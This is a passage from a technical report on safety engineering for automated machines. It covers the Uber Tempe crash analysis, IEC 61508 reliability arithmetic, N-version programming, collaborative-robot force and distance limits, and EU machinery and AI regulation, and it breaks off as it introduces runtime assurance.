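A test driver supervising a prototype has a harder job, because she may have to spot the problem herself, without a request to take over. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle with an operator in the driver's seat killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*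 (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the automated system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Reclassified her as "other" and predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | About 45 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Reclassified her as "other", partly in its path, and planned to steer round her |
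| 1.2 | 43.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle fully in its path; began a one-second delay before any braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengaged as the operator took the steering wheel |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time its classification of her changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that she was moving steadily across the road.

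Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. If braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the collision when the delay ended, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gently, but it would not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

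A rough calculation shows what this rule could cost. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. At 7 m/s², the maximum deceleration Uber allowed, it needed about 27 metres to stop. But if the brakes had reached that level immediately, it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph instead of 39. (Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so its own system would have achieved much less than that in 1.2 seconds.)

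The Volvo that Uber had converted came with its own automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. The companies said the system was switched off because both sets of radar used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals, and because the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems. A second safeguard can't be added as is if it interferes with the first. The NTSB nevertheless found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available while its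 own system was driving.

That left the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down about six seconds before impact and didn't look up for five seconds, by which time the software had already recognised an emergency. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

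But the NTSB also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. She had completed that route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had travelled it about 50,000 times. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of test drivers per car from two to one, according to Streetsblog USA. The NTSB listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

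Earlier in the same trip, the system had disengaged with an alert, and the operator had taken control three seconds later. So she could respond to an alarm, but she failed to keep watching when nothing was happening, as Uber's design required. Better software would have made the design less dependent on her attention. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised system would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact.

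### Remote assistance

Robotaxi companies have since moved the person from the driver's seat to an office. Remote assistants at Waymo, the largest US operator, mostly answer queries from the cars and don't steer them. Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. At about 43 cars per assistant, they can't watch every car continuously. An assistant usually gets involved only after the software has detected that it needs help.

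Remote assistance can be too slow when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. This was a common-cause failure, because the power cut both made the cars need help and overloaded the assistants who provided it.

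Koopman argues that Cruise removed its on-board safety drivers too early. A person in the car could have stopped it from dragging the woman, and might have slowed down earlier on seeing a pedestrian stranded in the next lane. That is plausible, but it would have depended on the supervisor still paying attention after many uneventful trips, which the supervisor in Tempe failed to do. Keeping a person in the car would also remove much of the economic reason for building a driverless taxi.

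The case for involving a person is stronger when the decision can wait. In Tempe, Uber relied on a person to spot a danger and react within seconds. In San Francisco, a remote assistant would only have had to tell a stationary car not to move. That is a much easier job, as long as the car stays still until someone answers and there are enough staff when many cars need help at once. An aircraft or a walking robot often can't wait for an answer, so it may need to switch automatically to a simpler controller that engineers trust.

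## How reliable must a safeguard be, and how is that calculated?

Safeguards such as gate switches, backup brakes and fallback controllers can fail too. Engineers have to decide how often a safeguard can be allowed to fail, then estimate whether their design will fail less often than that. In much of industry they follow IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, or one of the industry-specific standards derived from it.

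### From a tolerable risk to a target

In a basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. A hazard analysis establishes what the safety function must do, which is to stop the blade within one second when someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more. A risk assessment then establishes how reliably it must do so, based on whether a failure could cut off a hand or only bruise it, and whether people lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. The guide gives the required safety integrity level (SIL) as 2, but doesn't show the arithmetic.

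The arithmetic is short for a safeguard that rarely has to act. Suppose the controller of the fenced robot arm goes wrong once every two years and swings the arm hard enough to break the fence, unless a separate speed monitor cuts the power first. Each runaway swing is a "demand" on the monitor. If the factory will accept a broken fence once in 500 years, the monitor may fail on one demand in 250. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the general rule:

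PFD = h / d

Here PFD is the average probability of failure on demand, h is the tolerable rate of hazardous events and d is the rate of demands. For the monitor, 0.002 per year divided by 0.5 per year gives a PFD of 0.004.

The gate interlock needs a different measure because technicians open the gate 1,000 times a year. If the interlock fails, somebody will probably walk in within hours, so the measure should be how often it fails. For safeguards called on more than once a year, IEC 61508 sets the target as a number of dangerous failures per hour. Suppliers of safety equipment such as PR electronics and Pepperl+Fuchs publish the target ranges for safeguards above and below that threshold.

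| Level | Probability of failure on demand (up to one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more than one demand a year) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The speed monitor therefore needs SIL 2. The two columns match at about one demand a year. At that rate, a safeguard that fails on one demand in 100 allows an average of one hazardous event per century (876,000 hours), or about 10⁻⁶ per hour.

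Machine builders often use another standard, ISO 13849, which has five "performance levels", from a to e, also based on dangerous failures per hour. Level d corresponds to SIL 2 and level e to SIL 3.

The hardest number to justify in the calculation is often h. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008) criticises the standard's definition of tolerable risk as risk that is acceptable "based on the current values of society". More than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads, and Germans kept driving, so the roads were safe by this definition, as any other country's would be, whatever the death toll. The definition also doesn't specify whose acceptance counts, which matters because a tenfold change in h moves the target by one SIL. Part 5 of the standard includes a more qualitative method, called a risk graph, for cases where nobody can justify a number.

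### One channel, two channels and shared causes

Suppose the speed monitor has an undetected dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure every 114 years. A failure is undetected if nothing reveals it until somebody tests the monitor or the arm runs away. Technicians test the monitor once a year.

If λ is the failure rate, the probability that the monitor has failed by t hours after a test is about λt. It starts near zero and climbs to λT just before the next test, where T is the time between tests. With T at 8,760 hours, λT is 0.00876. A demand can come at any moment in the year, so the probability of failure on demand is the average over the year:

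λT / 2 = 4.4 × 10⁻³

This is within SIL 2, but it narrowly misses the target of 0.004. Each SIL spans a factor of ten, so a safeguard can meet the required SIL and still miss its target. Testing every six months would halve the figure to 0.0022.

The factory could instead fit a second monitor, so that either one can cut the power. If the two fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time t is (λt)². Averaged over the year, this gives:

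(λT)² / 3 = 2.6 × 10⁻⁵

That would be SIL 4. (Squaring the single monitor's average gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low. Both monitors are most likely to be dead at the same time of year, just before the test.)

But the monitors are also open to common-cause failures. They might share a power supply or a damp cabinet, or a technician might set both of them wrongly on the same afternoon. Engineers write β for the fraction of failures that have a shared cause. If β is 5%, there are two terms to add:

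- Shared causes: βλT / 2 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁴
- Separate failures of both monitors: ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 = 2.3 × 10⁻⁵

The total is 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3, and about 90% of it comes from the shared causes. The second monitor makes the safeguard 18 times less likely to fail, compared with 171 times if there were no shared causes. A third or fourth monitor of the same kind would add little. If the shared causes disable all the monitors together, adding monitors can reduce the probability of failure by at most a factor of 1/β, or 20, compared with a single monitor.

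Common-cause failures can also dominate in larger systems. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop from a cross-industry group, analyses a system that shuts valves when the pressure in a plant gets too high. The system has redundant electronics, two shut-off valves and three pressure sensors, any two of which can trigger a shutdown. The calculation assumes that 10% of sensor and valve failures have a common cause (β = 10%). The whole system's probability of failure on demand is 1.29 × 10⁻³, of which the valves contribute 1.05 × 10⁻³. Putting the workshop's data into its formula shows that common causes account for about nine-tenths of the valves' share.

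That result assumes the yearly test finds every fault. The workshop's example valve test checks whether the valve moves and how quickly, but not whether it leaks internally, and internal leaks account for 15% of valve failures. A leak could then go unnoticed for years. Allowing for imperfect tests and a higher β among the three sensors, the system reduces risk by a factor of 295 instead of 777. It still meets SIL 2, but by a much smaller margin.

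β is difficult to know for a new design. The 61508 Association observes that engineers typically use the most conservative value without evaluating it properly. This errs on the side of safety, but most of the result then often depends on a default value. For the two speed monitors, a β of 1% would give 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ (SIL 4), and a β of 10% would give 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ (SIL 3). The more reliable way to reduce β is to make the channels different. For example, one monitor could measure the motor's speed and the other the arm's movement, with separate power supplies.

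In the pressure example, the electronics, including the computer, contribute only 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, about 0.15% of the total. The calculation counts only random hardware failures, so it leaves out bugs in the computer's program.

### Why software gets a different kind of grade

A relay burns out or sticks at an unpredictable moment, but engineers can estimate a failure rate from the records of thousands of relays. Software doesn't wear out. The Therac-25's race condition was in the program all along, and fast typing triggered it. Engineers call this a systematic failure, which follows deterministically from a cause and will recur until somebody changes the design, procedure or other factor responsible. How often it happens depends on how often the triggering conditions arise. The same program can fail repeatedly in one clinic and never in another, so there is no single failure rate λ to put into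 the formulas.

IEC 61508 therefore grades software by how people develop it. Part 3 of the standard covers specification, design, coding, testing and later changes, and asks for more rigorous techniques at higher levels. The resulting grade is called systematic capability. A SIL 3 safety function needs hardware with a calculated failure rate in the SIL 3 range, and software that its developers wrote using the methods for SIL 3. (Aircraft software has a similar system of levels, which a later section describes.)

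Using good development methods doesn't establish a failure rate. It is hard to see how anyone could check that software developed with SIL 3 methods fails dangerously less than once in ten million hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods can't measure software reliability at the levels that life-critical systems need. This explains why the standards prescribe development processes instead of requiring a measured failure rate. The makers of the Therac-25 instead assigned probabilities without justifying them.

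Ladkin's more practical complaint is that the standard's sequence of steps fits software badly. It has one stage for hazard analysis, near the beginning, but new hazards appear at every later stage. For a level crossing, the first analysis might identify the hazard that the barrier stays up when a train approaches. But nobody can ask what happens if the cable from the train sensor breaks until someone has designed the crossing, or whether the code is ambiguous until someone has chosen a programming language. The standard did say that further analyses "may be necessary", but Ladkin found no guidance on how to fit them in. He was writing before the current edition of 2010.

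Leveson argues that most software accidents come from wrong specifications, which is also a problem for this approach. A team can follow every technique for SIL 3 and still faithfully implement a wrong requirement. IEC knew about this problem, since its guide lists incorrect specifications among the causes of dangerous failure, but it is harder to prescribe a technique for noticing what everyone has overlooked.

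Operating history is another kind of evidence, which engineers call "proven in use". The IEC has revised its guidance on this for the third edition of the standard. Such evidence needs to be interpreted carefully because a clean record can mislead, as the Therac-20's did.

Disciplined development very probably reduces the number of bugs, and it leaves records that an assessor can check. But "SIL 3" refers to a calculated failure rate when applied to a valve and to a way of working when applied to a program. Someone who treats a program's SIL 3 rating as a calculated failure rate will be overconfident in the program.

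### Would several programs fail independently?

If one program can't be shown to be reliable enough, several together might be. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and a voter picks the majority output. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, at least two will fail on about three inputs in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from a common specification, and the experimenters ran each version on a million inputs. The versions were individually very reliable, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that two or more of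 them failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict.

This can happen even if the programmers never speak to one another, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are tricky, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program still fails on one input in 1,000 overall. But any two programs fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate for independent programs. If three programs vote, the majority fails on about 2.8 inputs in 10,000. Voting therefore makes the system between three and four times more reliable than a single program, compared with more than 300 times if the programs failed independently.

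The experiment shows that engineers can't multiply the versions' failure probabilities together, though extra versions may still help. It was a single experiment, and Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, points out that Knight and Leveson attached many caveats and limited their conclusion to the problem they had set. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

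Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in how the teams work would do little to prevent the faults that cause joint failures, so using different teams may not make the programs fail more independently. Butler and Finelli add that nobody could confirm independence by experiment at very high reliability. Showing that two programs almost never fail together would require running them long enough to see how often they do, which is as impractical as testing one program to the same standard.

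The question is topical again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and the cost of writing N programs was always a major objection to the method. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started generating many versions from one specification. But versions from the same language model may well share more mistakes than versions from 27 people.

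### How the standards treat learned components

Both kinds of grade are hard to meet with a learned component. If the wheeled robot's network misses one person in 1,000, and someone steps into the robot's path once an hour, the network fails dangerously about once every 1,000 hours. That is a hundred times the maximum rate SIL 1 allows.

Even that rate would hold only in conditions like those of the test. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed at a hospital with a different mix of patients. If rare cases are more common there, the system makes more errors, even though the software is the same. Grading the development process doesn't work well either, because a learned component has no written specification to start from.

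A second network might not help much either. The National Academies describe a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. Two networks that learned from the same photographs could both learn to rely on the snow, and would then misidentify the same animals.

International standards bodies have started to address this. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, notes that mature safety standards don't cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. TR 5469 is still current, but as a technical report it offers guidance and sets no binding requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards has published an identical text as an Indian standard, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

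TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology using existing safety standards. Those standards aren't enough for class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. They can't identify such methods for class III. A single component can contain technology from several classes. For example, the ordinary code libraries that a neural network runs on may be class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III.

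The report then considers what the technology is used for.

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make decisions (for example, it only runs diagnostics) |
| B1 | A tool used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | A tool used only in development, for a function that can't |
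| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, and sealed off so that it can't affect it |

If the wheeled robot's network decides when to stop for people, it is at level A1. At levels A to C, class II technology needs extra requirements, and according to the report, class III has no known adequate methods. Training at these levels must also finish before the component goes into use. At level D, the existing standards are enough for all three classes, and the component may keep learning during use.

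This classification helps organise the problem, but it leaves the hardest part to the engineer. A person-detecting network belongs in class II if additional methods can make it safe enough and in class III if none can, so she has to know whether such methods exist before she can classify it.

IEC is adding these classes to the third edition of IEC 61508. Voting on the final text of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's catalogue entry for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*, and the 2010 edition applies until then.

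In a draft of Part 1 that BSI opened for comment, the standard applies to class I software. It also applies to class II software when the standard is used together with ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft makes no such provision for class III. The scope of the draft Part 3 also mentions classes II and III, but BSI's text doesn't make clear what applies to them. The final versions may have settled this.

A note in the draft of Part 1 says that SILs can apply to hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore offer a SIL 3 computer running a class III network. A hurried buyer might not notice that the rating covers faults in the computer but not whether the network recognises people.

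TS 22440 is meant to supply the missing requirements. BSI says a joint group from the international committees on AI and functional safety is developing it. Part 1 will contain the requirements, as DIN's *Artificial intelligence* explains, and Part 3 will contain examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The new edition of IEC 61508 may therefore appear before the specification it relies on is complete.

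TS 22440 will also cover conventional safeguards that protect people from an AI-controlled machine. This seems the easier route for now, because engineers can calculate the reliability of the conventional part. But they still need to know how often it will have to act. Suppose the factory replaces the arm's old controller with a learned one, and runaway swings go from one every two years to one a year. The tolerable probability of failure for the speed monitor then falls from 0.004 to 0.002. A single monitor tested every six months has a probability of failure of 0.0022, so it would no longer be good enough.

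## How are robots that work among people limited and approved?

When a factory takes down the fence so that a worker can stand beside a robot arm and pass it castings, engineers have two main ways to protect her. They can make the arm slow down and stop before she reaches it, or they can let it touch her and limit how hard the contact is. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, describes both methods (ISO, 2016). It also covers two simpler arrangements. In one, the arm stands still while anyone is near. In the other, it moves only when a worker guides it by hand.

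### Keeping a distance

The method that avoids contact is called speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track the nearest person, and the controller slows or stops the arm if she comes closer than the protective separation distance. That distance has to allow for everything that can happen before the arm is still:

S = v(r + b) + ur + d + C + Z

- v(r + b) is how far the person walks, at speed v, during the system's reaction time r and the arm's braking time b.
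- ur is how far the arm travels, at speed u, before the brakes start to act.
- d is the arm's stopping distance once they do.
- C is the intrusion distance, meaning how far a hand can reach into the sensors' field before they detect it.
- Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm.

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the arm moves directly towards her at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. C and Z together come to 0.2 metres. She walks 0.64 metres in the 0.4 seconds before the arm stops, and the arm covers 0.1 metres before it brakes. The total is 0.64 + 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 metres.

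More than half of that is her own walking. A slower arm needs less room mainly because it stops sooner, which gives her less time to approach. If the brakes always slow the arm at the same rate, the distances are:

| Arm speed (m/s) | Braking time (s) | Stopping distance (m) | Separation distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
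| 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

A robot arm can keep working but slow down as a worker comes closer, whereas a gate interlock would stop it outright. Fewer interruptions give workers less reason to bypass the safeguard.

The walking speed of 1.6 m/s comes from ISO 13855, the standard on how far safeguards must be from a hazard. The 2010 edition (ISO, 2010) doesn't cover people who run, jump or fall. Someone running at 4 m/s would need 2.05 metres in the example above, so she would reach an arm set up for 1.09 metres before it stopped.

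If a camera and a neural network took half a second to react instead of a tenth, the distance would nearly double, to 2.13 metres. A more serious problem is that the formula only works if the sensors detect the person. C and Z cover small errors of position, but no separation distance helps if the network doesn't recognise her. A laser scanner avoids this problem because it can stop the arm for any object in the zone, even a trolley, without recognising what it is. The scanner and the stop circuit still form a safety function, so they need a performance level of their own.

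Installers can test the result directly. *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), a protocol from COVR, a European project on collaborative robots, has the tester measure the gap that remains after the arm has fully stopped. It calls for a separate result for each test, because the gap can vary with the size of the obstacle, the arm and the sensors. Even moving or tilting the same sensor changes C.

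### Limiting the force of contact

A person whose job is to hand things to a robot arm can't keep a distance from it, so the alternative is to accept contact and limit its force and pressure. ISO/TS 15066 allows about twice as much force and pressure for a brief blow, after which the person can recoil, as for clamping, where the arm traps part of the person's body against something.

A designer has to convert a force limit into a speed limit. A simple way is to treat the body as a spring of stiffness k, and assume that all the energy of the collision goes into compressing it. Then ½μv² = F²/2k, which gives the highest safe speed:

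v = F / √(μk)

Here F is the force limit, v is the speed at which the arm and the person approach each other, and μ combines the moving mass of the arm, m, with the mass of the body part, M, so that 1/μ = 1/m + 1/M. Suppose the limit for a blow to the chest is 280 newtons, the chest has a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 40 kg, and the arm has a moving mass of 10 kg. Then μ is 8 kg and the speed limit is 0.63 m/s. If the arm picks up a 10 kg casting, the speed limit falls to 0.48 m/s. The arm must move slower still if the person is walking towards it.

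Pressure needs a separate limit from force, because a modest force can do a lot of damage through a small area. A push of 140 newtons exerts 14 newtons per square centimetre through a padded surface of 10 cm², but 700 newtons per square centimetre through a metal edge of 0.2 cm². An arm that is harmless with a rubber gripper can therefore be dangerous with a blade, even at the same force and speed.

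Robotiq's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, an e-book from a maker of robot grippers, credits the University of Mainz with the specification's chart of forces and pressures. Researchers there pressed a small metal probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each person first felt pain. The force limits also draw on published research on minor injuries such as bruises.

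Control Design's *ISO/TS 15066:2016 takes a step closer to human-robot interaction* describes the aim as avoiding "pain or discomfort", but the limits don't quite achieve that. Each pressure limit is the 75th percentile of the recorded values, so about three-quarters of the readings were at or below it, and most of the volunteers would presumably have felt at least some pain at the limit.

The volunteers' pain does not show whether they would have been injured, and researchers can't ethically injure them to find out. For a hand or forearm, pain seems a fair proxy for injury and probably a cautious one, since pressure usually hurts before it damages anything. It is a worse proxy for the head, because a blow can injure the brain without much pressure on the skin, and worse still for the eyes. The volunteers' pain is also a poor guide to the risk for people unlike them. A gentle shove could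 make a frail person fall and break a hip, even if the contact stayed within every limit. The Mainz figures come from one study of healthy adults, which is a reasonable basis for rules about factory workers but a weak one for robots in care homes.

### Approving the application and not just the arm

As the blade example shows, nobody can judge whether an arm is safe around people by looking at the arm alone. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative applications". It also moves the rules on distance and contact, along with most of the rest of the supplement ISO/TS 15066, into Part 2, the installer's part. The revision describes the robot's safety functions and their required performance in more detail, and adds cybersecurity requirements.

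Part 1, which is for manufacturers, treats the robot as "an incomplete machine" (ISO, 2025). The manufacturer can show that the arm stays within its speed limit and stops on command. Someone else has to choose the gripper, measure the contact forces and check that nobody can get trapped against a wall.

Sirris, a Belgian research centre, notes that robots that met the 2011 editions were presumed to comply with the EU's old Machinery Directive. The new edition gives makers the same presumption under the new Machinery Regulation only if the EU has recognised it under that law.

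ISO 10218 applies only to industrial settings. Part 1 excludes medical robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. A robot that carries linen down a hospital corridor therefore needs a different standard, even if it uses the same arm as an industrial robot.

### Robots that can fall over

ISO 13482 is the standard for service robots, and its current edition dates from 2014. A replacement is at the final draft stage, with requirements based on the conditions of physical contact between robots and people. ISO is also preparing ISO 25785-1 for factory robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This standard is much further from completion. ISO lists it as a committee draft, so national bodies still have to vote on later drafts. A second part, on installing these robots, is to follow.

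*Robots humanoïdes* (2026), Le Fil Robotique's summary of a buyers' guide, reports that the guide covers five ISO texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots, including these two, and that none had been published as of September 2026. Neither of the two appears to have been published by early December.

Both methods above are harder to apply to a walking robot. Cutting its power may make it fall, so the separation formula can't simply use a braking distance. A robot 1.7 metres tall can fall in any direction and land on anyone within about 1.7 metres, which is already more than the 1.09 metres calculated for the arm. Force limiting doesn't help much either, because the robot's head could hit the ground at the 7 m/s calculated earlier, more than ten times the speed limit in the chest example. Designers could soften the impact by making the robot crouch as it falls or by padding it, but they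 would need an agreed test, such as a standard provides, to show how well this worked.

ISO 25785-1 will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it will not cover robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, for example by remote control. That second limit could matter because most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often need a remote operator, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The federation's press release, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), puts sales of full-size humanoids at about 7,000 in 2025, compared with 117,500 transport and logistics robots. It lists safety standards among the challenges that limit wider use.

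*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, while fewer dealt with standards. It also found that the key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

China is planning standards on a larger scale. A draft guideline from its industry ministry proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by* (2026). 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that on 2 December the ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety. A planned standard on ethical design would require the robot to wait for the user's active confirmation before any intimate physical contact. Because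 these standards are still only planned, it is too early to compare their limits with ISO's.

### What European law requires from January 2027

In Europe, the Machinery Regulation will replace the old directive on 20 January 2027, before the standards for walking robots are ready. Makers can sell a robot without following a standard, but they must then show directly that it meets the law's general requirements, which leaves more room for dispute. Le Fil Robotique explains that the same humanoid may come under different standards on a production line and as a service robot, so a buyer should decide what it will do, and near whom, before talking to suppliers.

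The regulation's requirements on interlocks, restarts and remote supervision apply to these robots as they do to other machines. For robots with self-evolving behaviour, IBF Solutions quotes the rule that the risk assessment must also include hazards that are foreseeable, when the machine goes on sale, as "an intended evolution" of its behaviour. For example, if a delivery robot is meant to learn shorter routes through a warehouse, its maker must consider before selling it whether those routes might run through places where people work.

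Self-evolving safety components need independent assessment whether the maker sells them separately or builds them into a robot. The European Parliament lists machinery with such embedded systems as a separate category.

Whether the rule applies depends largely on what "self-evolving" means. The regulation gives no explicit technical definition, according to an article published by both Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, and Cristal Standards (2025). Most networks learn during training and stay fixed in use, so on a narrow reading they no longer evolve and the rule doesn't apply to them. The article favours a broader reading based on what the system can do, not only on when it learns.

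The phrase "an intended evolution" seems to support the narrow reading, since a fixed network no longer evolves. The purpose of independent assessment supports the broad reading, because a network that detects people can miss someone, and is just as hard to inspect, whether or not it is still learning. Certification companies have a commercial interest in the broad reading, which would bring them more work. The broad reading makes more sense as safety policy, but a maker could reasonably argue for the narrow one from the text.

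The European Commission could help by taking a position in its official guide to the regulation. According to IBF Solutions, the Commission planned to publish the guide in the last quarter of 2026 and had released draft chapters on selected requirements in October.

Both readings give makers a reason to keep learned software out of safety functions. A robot arm can use a neural network to choose its movements while a laser scanner and a conventional circuit stop it when someone comes close. This separation is harder for a walking robot. If the robot has to crouch to become safe, and a learned controller makes it crouch, that controller seems to be performing a safety function.

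### The AI Act's revised timetable

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has rules for AI safety components on matters such as training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these rules to the Machinery Regulation. The requirements that the Commission still has to write must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the Commission's text within two months.

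This leaves about eighteen months in which the Machinery Regulation applies without the new requirements. Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation think this is dangerous. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), they imagine a forklift truck whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. The AI fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver brakes just in time. Afterwards nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault, because there is no record.

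EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives a calmer account. The stated aim is to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, and the general safety requirements apply in full in the meantime, so a forklift that fails to brake for people could break them whether or not any rule mentions AI. But EUROGIP accepts that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

The eighteen months result mostly from postponement. The AI Act's rules were all due to apply by August 2027, but the Omnibus delayed those for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. Keeping machinery under the AI Act would therefore have protected the forklift driver sooner only if lawmakers had also kept the old date. Ståhl and Romani are more convincing when they say that nobody yet knows how fully the Commission will carry the requirements over. They slightly overstate their case when they write that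 the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, because it requires makers to enable self-evolving safety systems to record their decisions. Whether the forklift would need to keep such a record depends again on whether its network counts as self-evolving.

Until the EU recognises AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, makers may use those written for the AI Act, and makers who do so will be presumed to comply with the AI requirements those standards cover. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, counts one published standard, on quality management. That standard could help a company organise its work, but it doesn't set a limit on how many people a detector may miss.

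The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The recitals, which explain the law's aims, leave the intended purpose to the provider and exclude systems meant solely for purposes such as convenience or user assistance. Ståhl and Romani worry that further narrowing could exclude AI-supported braking. Under the current definition, a provider could not avoid coverage just by calling an emergency brake "driver assistance", because the brake's failure would still endanger people. The same reasoning seems to cover a humanoid's balance controller, which is meant to keep the robot walking, because the robot may fall on someone if the controller fails.

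## How can a controller that nobody can verify be allowed to act?

A factory can run a robot arm on an unverified neural network because a laser scanner can stop the arm whatever the network commands. Cars and aircraft need a more elaborate safeguard, since a car takes distance to stop and an aircraft can't stop in flight. Runtime assurance extends the scanner's principle to these machines. A monitor switches control from the untrusted controller to a trusted fallback when the machine nears the edge of its safety envelope, the set of states from which engineers can still guarantee a safe outcome under stated assumptions.

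### The Simplex architecture

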